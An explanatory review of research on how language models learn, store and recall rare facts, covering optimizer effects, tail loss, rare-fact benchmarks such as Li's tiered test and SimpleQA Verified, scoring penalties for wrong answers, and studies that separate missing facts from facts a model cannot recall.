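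The team trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often, but most appeared rarely. Every optimizer tested reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common people. On the rare ones, Muon was substantially more accurate than Adam, and Adam was more accurate than gradient descent. The team also proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, Muon learns frequent and rare facts almost equally well, while gradient descent can leave the worst-learned fact with a probability close to zero.

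The comparison of common with rare people has the ceiling problem described earlier. Models also learn faster in general with Muon. On ordinary web text, the same kind of model had a loss of 3.57 after 10,000 steps with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. The Muon model could therefore do better on rare people because it is further along in training. Comparing the two optimizers at equal accuracy on moderately common people would show whether Muon helps specifically with rare people.

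Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, did compare models with equal average loss, but they measured something else. They trained models of about 160 and 350 million parameters on 3.15 and 4.19 billion tokens and divided token types into three groups with equal occurrences. For each group, they estimated how many independent directions the model's internal activity used. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the estimate is

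effective number of directions = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The number of directions in use is 4 if four directions have equal variation, but 1.9 if one has 70% of the variation and the other three have 10% each. The researchers widened one kind of layer in steps and fitted this number as proportional to width^β. If β is 1, doubling the width doubles the number of directions in use. NorMuon and Dion are optimizers related to Muon, and the fraction written after Dion limits how many directions each update can change.

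| Optimizer (160 million parameters) | β, common third | β, middle third | β, rare third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| NorMuon | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Dion, 1/16 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

For rare tokens, doubling the width multiplied the number of directions in use by about 2.0 with Muon and 1.4 with AdamW. The larger models gave similar values, 1.13 and 0.39. But the two optimizers differed most in the middle third of tokens by frequency, so Muon's effect isn't specific to rare tokens.

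To rule out the possibility that AdamW was simply behind in training, the researchers trained it for twice as many steps, until its average loss was close to that of Dion at 1/16. The β for rare tokens then fell to 0.18 for AdamW, against 0.40 for Dion, so models with similar average loss can differ internally. The AdamW figure is imprecise, because the fitted curve explained only 29% of the variation. More important, a model with unused directions may still predict rare tokens well. Reporting the loss for the same three groups would show whether the internal difference affects predictions.

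### What a gap in tail loss implies about ability

A model's expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = loss of an ideal reader + excess loss from the model's errors

A predictor that knew the true probability of every word in every context would still have a high loss on most rare words. If the true probability of "oryx" after "The zookeeper fed the" is one in a thousand, that predictor's loss on it is 6.9 nats. A model that gives it one in two thousand has a loss of 7.6, only 0.7 more. The difference between a model's loss on common words and its loss on rare ones is therefore a poor measure of what it has failed to learn.

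Comparing two models on the same text removes the ideal reader's part of the loss, which is the same for both. If the text is long enough, the model with the lower overall loss fits the language better. This doesn't hold for rare words alone, because a model can lower its loss on them by giving them more probability everywhere, even where they don't suit the context. Suppose that in some context a rare word follows 1% of the time and a common word 99% of the time.

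| | Probability given to the rare word | Loss when the rare word comes | Loss when the common word comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| Model that overrates the rare word | 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.081 |

The second reader has a much lower loss on the rare word but is worse overall. A lower loss on rare words is good evidence of better prediction only if the loss on common words is no higher. Researchers can also check whether the average probability a model gives to rare words across all contexts matches how often they occur, as Kar did for single tokens. A model that gives rare words too much probability in every context would fail this check.

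Even a real improvement in prediction may not improve the ability a user cares about. The convolution models in *Zoology* had a high loss on repeated names because they couldn't copy them, so that loss didn't show whether the models knew who the people were. In White and Arase's grammar tests, the probability of sentences with rare words fell sharply while accuracy hardly changed. Tail loss directly measures performance on tasks that use the probabilities themselves, such as text compression or keyboard suggestions. To learn whether a model knows what an oryx is, a researcher still has to ask it a question that depends on that knowledge.

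## Questions about rare facts

Tail loss measures how well a model predicts a rare word, while a direct question tests whether the model can supply the fact associated with it. Comparing common facts with rare ones requires measuring how rare each fact is, but facts are harder to count than words. For example, "Dante was born in Florence" and "the poet, a native of Florence" state the same fact, and a page that mentions both Dante and Florence may not state it at all.

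### Counting documents about a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) treated a fact as a link between two entities (named people, places or things). For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A program matched the names in each document to entries in a database, so "Dante" and "Alighieri" counted as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

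Models did better on trivia questions that had more relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% right when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were around ten thousand. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers sampled 100 questions from each range of counts, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the training text) and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on questions with few, because the original model had done poorly on those too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn common facts from relevant documents, but weak evidence about how they learn rare ones.

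The rare questions weren't harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant passage were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents.

The count is only a rough measure of how often a text states a fact. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A fact with a count of ten may therefore have only about three documents that state it. Counting just one of the two entities takes less computation, but among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either one alone had no correlation with accuracy.

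Counting documents also requires the training text, which most developers keep private. A public collection can partly substitute for it, because the counts for the same trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five collections.

Kandpal and colleagues also fitted a line to the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 documents. According to that line, a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern models have saturated the question sets that earlier studies used, which is why researchers have written harder ones.

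### Popular subjects can have rare facts

Rarity is much easier to measure by page views. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) created about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and ranked them by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that larger models improve mainly on popular facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped on rare ones too.

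The two measures of rarity may explain part of this disagreement. Page views measure how popular a question's subject is, but the answer can be easy to guess even when the subject is obscure. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, however obscure the subject, because a name often suggests a country. For questions about color, they often gave the most common answer, such as red. Small models can guess correctly in these ways as well as large ones can, which hides some of the benefit of size.

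Citation counts have a similar weakness. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists and compared the results with the scientists' citation counts. The rank correlation was 0.575. Scientists with fewer than 50 citations were each familiar to at most 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 were familiar to fewer than a quarter. Some of those large counts belonged to chemists or physicians with the same name. But every model recognized the creator of FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up transformers, who had only about 3,000 citations in the database. Tutorials and software manuals repeat that name far more often than academic papers do.

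Even an accurate measure of a subject's fame can be a poor guide to how rare a particular fact about it is. Li compared questions asking for a name with questions asking for a founding year, and grouped the questions by how many Wikipedia language editions have a page on the subject.

| Language editions | Questions | Correct, names | Correct, years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 points |
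| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 points |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 points |

Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. The type of subject matters too. Models answered questions about the founding years of journals more accurately than the number of language editions would predict, and questions about the founding years of towns much less accurately. A town's founding year may appear only in the history section of one page, while every bibliography that cites a journal adds text about its dates. Counting the documents that contain both the subject and the answer comes closest to measuring how rare the fact is.

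### Facts that a model has to store

Li's test avoids the problem of counting by sorting facts by which models get them right. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered candidate questions, and each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly.

| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers correctly | Example of what a question asks for |
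|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | The founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
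| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill is |

GPT-5 generated most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. The hard questions came from Wikidata and databases of academic papers, because a model can't reliably generate questions about facts it hasn't learned.

The test is based on an argument about storage. A model that has learned to add can answer any number of addition problems with the same parameters, but it has to store the founding year of each town separately because no rule gives the year. If the year could be any of about 500, recording it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. In earlier experiments, models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion such dates would take up 4.5 billion parameters, and better training methods couldn't reduce that by much.

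The test uses a sample of 1,400 answers to estimate how much else a model has stored. It stops working if a developer trains on the questions, because the answers would fit into a few thousand parameters. This is a real risk, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a public listing of the test, includes the responses of 170 models to each item.

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

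accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Accuracy is the average over the seven tiers. The line predicts 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. It explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active, as one would expect if facts are spread across all the parameters.

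The choice of questions strengthens this fit somewhat. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a larger reference model failed where a smaller one succeeded, which removes facts that don't follow the expected pattern. The hard tiers also cover a narrow range of knowledge, since 43% of their questions are about computer scientists. Individual models can also fall far from the line. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 74.8%, which the line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion.

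### Reasoning improves while rare facts stay level

Li used the fit to test whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. This analysis added release dates for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. Li did the same with developers' published scores on four other tests.

| Test | Content | Models | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | Facts from common to very rare | 100 | +0.13 points |
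| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 10 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | +1.99 points |

At a fixed size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond but made no measurable gain on Li's test. The 95% confidence interval for Li's test runs from −0.04 to +0.33 points a month, so progress of up to about 4 points a year is possible. A model would gain that much by growing to 1.8 times its size. The "Densing Law" claims that the number of parameters models need to do equally well halves every three and a half months. That rate would have added 1.3 points a month on Li's test, so the interval rules out the law for rare facts.

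Google's Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, for example, answered 65%, 64% and 68% of the tier 3 questions correctly, and 32%, 36% and 34% of the tier 4 questions. Recall in these tiers barely changed over three generations of models.

This is the strongest case of a tail test revealing something that averages hide. In most tests of rare words, better models did better on both common and rare items, and the main question was whether the gap between the two grew. Here exam scores rose for almost three years while scores on rare facts stayed level. If a buyer replaced an old model with a new one a tenth of its size because the two had the same exam scores, the fitted line predicts that the new model would score 16 points lower on Li's test. The exam average would not show this drop. The storage argument also gives a reason to expect this result, so it's less likely to be an accident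 of one question set.

One weakness is that the score counts "I don't know" as a failure. If newer models decline to answer more often, they could have learned more facts than older ones and still get the same score. But a version of the analysis that penalized wrong answers, and so favored declining over guessing, also showed no trend.

### Penalties and floors

The way a test scores wrong answers can change which model ranks first. Suppose a test has an easy tier and a hard tier with 100 questions each. When unsure, model G always guesses, and model D usually says "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer earns 0, or −1 if there is a penalty. A floor replaces a tier's negative total with zero.

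| | Model G | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tier: right, wrong, declined | 90, 10, 0 | 90, 0, 10 |
| Hard tier: right, wrong, declined | 20, 80, 0 | 10, 10, 80 |
| Score with no penalty | (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 | (90 + 10) / 2 = 50 |
| Score with a penalty | (80 − 60) / 2 = 10 | (90 + 0) / 2 = 45 |
| Score with a penalty and a floor | (80 + 0) / 2 = 40 | (90 + 0) / 2 = 45 |

Model G leads when wrong answers carry no penalty, falls far behind when they do, and recovers most of the difference when the test adds a floor. All three scores are reasonable summaries of the same answers. The first suits a user who can easily check each answer, and the second suits one for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The third is harder to justify because it stops counting wrong answers once a tier's total reaches zero.

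A floor also affects estimates of a model's size based on its score. Small models that guess gain the most from the floor, which flattens the line relating accuracy to size, so each extra point of accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size. With a penalty of one point, accuracy in Li's data rises by 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in size if there is a floor, and by 29.5 if there isn't. A model that scores 10 points higher than another would therefore be estimated to be 4 times as large with a floor and 2.2 times as large without one.

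### The audit of Li's size estimates

Most developers of closed models don't disclose how many parameters their models have, and Li's paper drew attention because it offered estimates. Its first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 10 trillion parameters. Two independent researchers reran the analysis in May 2026 and found two main problems.

First, the paper described tier scores that could be negative, but the code had replaced negative scores with zero. Second, the auditors flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard. These included 86 of the 345 questions about computer scientists, flagged because two or more researchers shared a name, and 45 of the 557 questions from Wikidata.

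Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Most of the change came from the floor. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815. The auditors took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to give the model's true size, and they didn't offer 1.5 trillion as that size.

The flat trend over time held up much better. The auditors repeated that analysis with and without the floor, allowed for differences between developers, and left out the reference models that had sorted the questions. In every version, the change was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction. They also accepted the basic idea that a test of stored facts can measure something about a model's capacity.

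In a reply, the author accepted the criticism and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and question set in about four days, with no outside review before publication. The estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under further combinations of scoring rules and open models listed in the reply. The author concluded that giving a single figure had been misleading and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

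Li's revised paper, whose figures appear above, removes the penalty. Tier scores then cannot be negative, so a floor at zero has no effect. The revision also drops 89 questions, which raises R² from 0.900 to 0.910 and changes individual size estimates by less than 5%. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range covers nearly the whole span between the auditors' estimate and the original one.

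Scoring without a penalty for wrong answers favors models that guess. When GPT-4.1 failed on a question in the three hardest tiers, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly declined to answer. The estimated sizes of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 therefore move in opposite directions as the penalty grows.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (with a floor) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
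|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| 1 point | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 points | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

Testing a larger open model would help check the line, since only two of the models used to fit it have more than a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. The revised line predicts that it will score about 79% on Li's test. A score well outside 71% to 87% would be evidence that the line doesn't extend to the largest models.

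### Why wrong answer keys collect in the tail

Errors in a test's answer key matter more for rare facts than for common ones because they are harder to spot. Most people would notice if a key gave the wrong capital for Norway, but if it gave the wrong year for a small museum, there may be only one other source to check it against.

The method of sorting questions makes this worse. Li's seventh tier contains questions for which no reference model's answer matched the key, so a question with a wrong key tends to end up there even if every model gives the true answer. When Li corrected the keys of a few such questions, all of them moved from tier 7 to tier 5, so the facts were only moderately rare. A wrong key can also make a model lose points for a right answer, while another that has learned the same mistake from the same database gains them.

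Li's checks show that Wikidata's accuracy depends on the kind of fact. It was right about where rivers end in every case checked, but about three quarters of its entries for company headquarters failed, mostly because the companies had moved. For sculptures, it sometimes named the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the artist. Other questions had no clear answer. For example, "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to a county elsewhere.

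OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure questions from 2024, had similar faults. It included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian towns, so knowledge of one narrow topic noticeably affected the score. Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the answers against other sources.

The team recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each stage. Checking the answers and accepting a sensible range for numbers raised it from 54.0 to 58.4. Accepting a range added 1.9 of those points without removing any questions, so strict marking had made the model look more ignorant than it was. The team then discarded questions that three older models had all answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6. This keeps the test hard, but it also makes the score depend on which models the team used as a filter.

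### Scores of leading models in 2026

The best scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This rise is consistent with the flat trend in open models, because Google hasn't disclosed either model's size and the newer one may be larger.

Published scores on this test aren't always comparable, partly because they treat declined questions differently. Haas and colleagues combine the share of all questions that a model gets right (a) with the share of attempted questions that it gets right (b):

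F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

GPT-5's results on another factual test from Google show the effect. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and correctly answered 55.7% of all questions, or 64.3% of those it attempted. Its F1 would be 59.7%, the same as that of a model that attempted every question and got 59.7% right. F1 therefore rewards declining over answering wrongly, but much less than a full-point penalty for each wrong answer would.

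The wording of the prompt affects how often models decline to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, an independent run of the test, originally gave models only the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. Models then declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%, and Epoch AI withdrew its earlier scores. The new scores compare models on more equal terms but include more lucky guesses.

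Li's test uses a different prompt, which invites models to answer "I don't know" about researchers they can't identify. The test's results by tier cover several leading models from 2026.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% | 82.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% | 80.5% |
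| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 100% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 18% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 100% | 99% | 97% | 81% | 38% | 12% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 100% | 99% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 8% | 69.8% |

All five models score within a point of each other in tier 1, but the best and worst are 30 points apart in tier 5. A test that used only the first three tiers would barely distinguish them.

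Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are a good pair for testing whether similar models differ more on rare material. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, on which Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and Opus 4.7 scores 156.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 4.6, the older model, does better on rare facts, by 3 points in tier 4, 16 in tier 5 and 14 in tier 6. The gap in tier 5 is about 3.5 times its standard error, given roughly 180 questions per tier, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

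Two other explanations are more plausible than a large loss of knowledge. The gap in log-odds is nearly the same in all three tiers (0.7, 0.8 and 0.7), so most of the widening from tier 4 to tier 5 comes from the ceiling on accuracy. Li also attributes the falling scores of recent Opus models mainly to their declining to answer more often, and a model that declines may still know the fact. The same happened earlier with Claude Sonnet, where version 3.7 declined 15% of tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% on the whole test, while Sonnet 4 declined 85% and scored 51.1%.

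A model can hallucinate, or state something false as fact, less often by knowing more or by declining more questions, and only knowing more would raise its score on rare facts. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported in November that Google's model narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on benchmarks and was the least likely to hallucinate. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for each tier would let readers see whether a low hallucination rate comes from knowing more or declining more, and apply whatever penalty suits their use.

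## Telling missing facts from facts a model cannot recall

When a model names the wrong bassist for an obscure band, it may never have stored the right name, or it may have stored the name and failed to produce it. An ordinary score on rare facts doesn't distinguish these two mistakes. A larger model or more training text could supply a missing fact, while reasoning before answering or further training in answering questions might be enough for the model to produce a fact it has stored.

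*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates missing facts from facts a model cannot recall by testing each fact in several ways. It calls a fact encoded if a model can reproduce it in a context like its training text, and known if the model can also answer questions about it.

### Ten questions about one fact

The team's benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts and wrote ten questions about each, using web search to discard questions with more than one answer. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

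Two questions test encoding. Both begin with the Wikipedia article, cut off before Paterson's name. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other asks who the bassist was. Four more questions leave out the article. Two ask for the bassist, and two name the bassist and ask for the band. Each pair has one question worded like Wikipedia and one worded casually. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the four without the article.

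The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and computed

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out answers too vague to mark. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It has encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without reasoning first, since reasoning might let it work out something it hasn't stored. It knows the fact only if it passes all four open questions. The scores below are invented.

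| Question | Correct out of 8 | Correct out of 8, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 | not used |
| Article, then a question about the bassist | 7 | not used |
| Who was the bassist? (Wikipedia's wording) | 6 | 8 |
| Who was the bassist? (casual wording) | 6 | 7 |
| Which band? (Wikipedia's wording) | 2 | 6 |
| Which band? (casual wording) | 1 | 6 |

This model has encoded the fact, because it passes the second question. It can't name the band from the bassist without reasoning first, but it passes all four open questions when it does reason. The fact therefore fits "recall with thinking", one of the five profiles.

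| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

### Results for large and small models

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models. The table gives the share of facts in four of the profiles for seven of them.

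| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% |
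| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts but directly recalled only 72% and 62% of them, respectively. Even with reasoning, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures by nearly seven to one for Gemini 3 Pro and three to one for GPT-5.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had encoded almost the same share of the facts. GPT-4.1 recalled more without reasoning, but GPT-5 led by 84% to 77% when the count included facts the models knew only with reasoning, so which model is better on these facts depends on whether the user lets them reason.

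As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures rose partly because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall. Of the facts it had encoded, the smallest model directly recalled 6% and the largest 47%, so size seems to have improved recall too, unless many of the small model's successes on the encoding test were guesses. Calderon and colleagues, who report these figures, conclude instead that size increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its access to it.

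### Popular and rare facts

To study rarity, the researchers compared Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with its results on facts from the least-visited fifth.

| | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Encoded facts recalled directly or with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

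Most of this model's errors on rare facts are failures of recall. Out of 100 rare facts, it had failed to encode 5 or 6, and had encoded about 35 others but couldn't recall them directly.

The gap in encoding is small, but both scores are close to 100%, so this is weaker evidence that popularity hardly affects storage. Rare facts were missing 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), whereas encoded rare facts failed direct recall only 2.4 times as often as encoded popular ones. The figure of 11 is rough, because the popular facts are a fifth of the benchmark and only about two of them were missing.

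Reasoning narrowed the recall gap from 21 points to about 12. It recovered more rare facts than popular ones because more of the rare facts were encoded but not directly recallable. Of the facts in that state, it recovered only 55% of the rare ones, compared with 73% of the popular ones.

### What the encoding test could mistake for storage

A model might guess the missing name from the article text before it, which has a median length of 100 words. The added sentences may have helped in the same way in the reminder experiment with small BabyLM models. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess. They also found that when models trained to reason couldn't recall facts directly, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts but at most 20% of the others. The encoding test therefore measures something relevant to recall, although easily guessed facts might pass both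 tests. A more direct check would use pages about events after a model's training ended, where every success must be a guess or an inference.

The scoring rule itself also creates a gap, because a model needs one success out of two to count as encoding a fact but four out of four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article.

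Chance of counting as encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

Chance of counting as known = 0.9⁴ = 66%

This resembles GPT-5's result, but the hypothetical model does equally well on both kinds of question. A real model's results for the same fact are correlated, which shrinks the artificial gap but doesn't remove it.

Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both questions about the later-mentioned item, such as the bassist, for 82.9% of its encoded facts. It passed both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only 65%. About half of its apparent failures of direct recall under the rule would disappear if the test asked only for the later-mentioned item.

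Reverse questions are worth including because a person who knows the fact could answer either way. But the encoding test never checks whether the model can get from the bassist to the band. Calderon and colleagues argue that this link is usually present, because models did about as well or better on reverse questions when they could choose from four answers. However, a model may be able to eliminate wrong answers, so choosing the right one is weaker evidence of storage than producing it.

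### Cues from the start of the answer

A cue can test whether a model is close to producing an answer it failed to give. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times in a row, but it picked the right word from four options regardless of their order. When the researchers added that the word began with "u", the model gave the right answer in all 20 samples, compared with none of another 20 without the letter.

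Across six models, giving the models the correct first letter raised success on previously failed English words to 61.6%, compared with 11.2% for trying again without a hint. A wrong letter lowered success to 4.8%. The models may have retrieved a stored word or searched among words that fit both the definition and the letter. Xia and colleagues couldn't fully separate these explanations.

They also tested how much inference helps on a multiple-choice test. When they replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition, models picked the substitute 28% to 41% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the right word was an option, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the substitute. Elimination alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the correct choices.

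Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answers to factual questions. For answers of at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models, even though larger models made fewer errors overall.

But the first token of an answer is also a clue. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer and gave the model each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They compared first tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability, in cases where the correct one wasn't among the model's likely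 candidates.

The four models in this test changed their answers about as often after a wrong start as after the right one. They continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases (chance is 50%). The models therefore seem to have stored something about many of these answers, but giving them a start probably also works by narrowing the possibilities.

Cues don't help with every kind of question. Xia and colleagues' cue recovered only 2% of the 300 facts they tried that weren't about vocabulary. Their result may differ from Sok and colleagues' because the 300 facts included arithmetic and because the cues differed in size, since one token can be a whole word.

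### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

It's surprising that reasoning helps a model recall a bassist's name, since no chain of logical steps leads to it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes by changing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning text before it answered.

Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. Too much filler lowered the scores, and no amount of it matched the full benefit of real reasoning over many attempts.

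The other cause is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when the researchers gave it the facts from that reasoning, with the answer removed. Across both question sets in the study, giving the model such facts provided most of the benefit of reasoning.

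A model can also invent the related facts. On a second set of questions, about named people and things, 71.1% of answers were right when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions may cause both kinds of error, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose stated facts were all true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the checker used web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly.

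Training may determine how much a model gains from reasoning. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason were more consistently correct when they reasoned. Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, more often produced at least one right answer in eight attempts but became less consistent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained to reason don't, by default, reason in the best way for recall, and that rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning can improve this.

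Other training can make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialist field cut its score on open trivia questions from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This suggests that the model still stored facts it could no longer recall. However, the tests cover different facts. The trivia test also required an exact match, so a change in how the model phrased its answers could explain part of the drop.

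### Why size still matters for the most obscure facts

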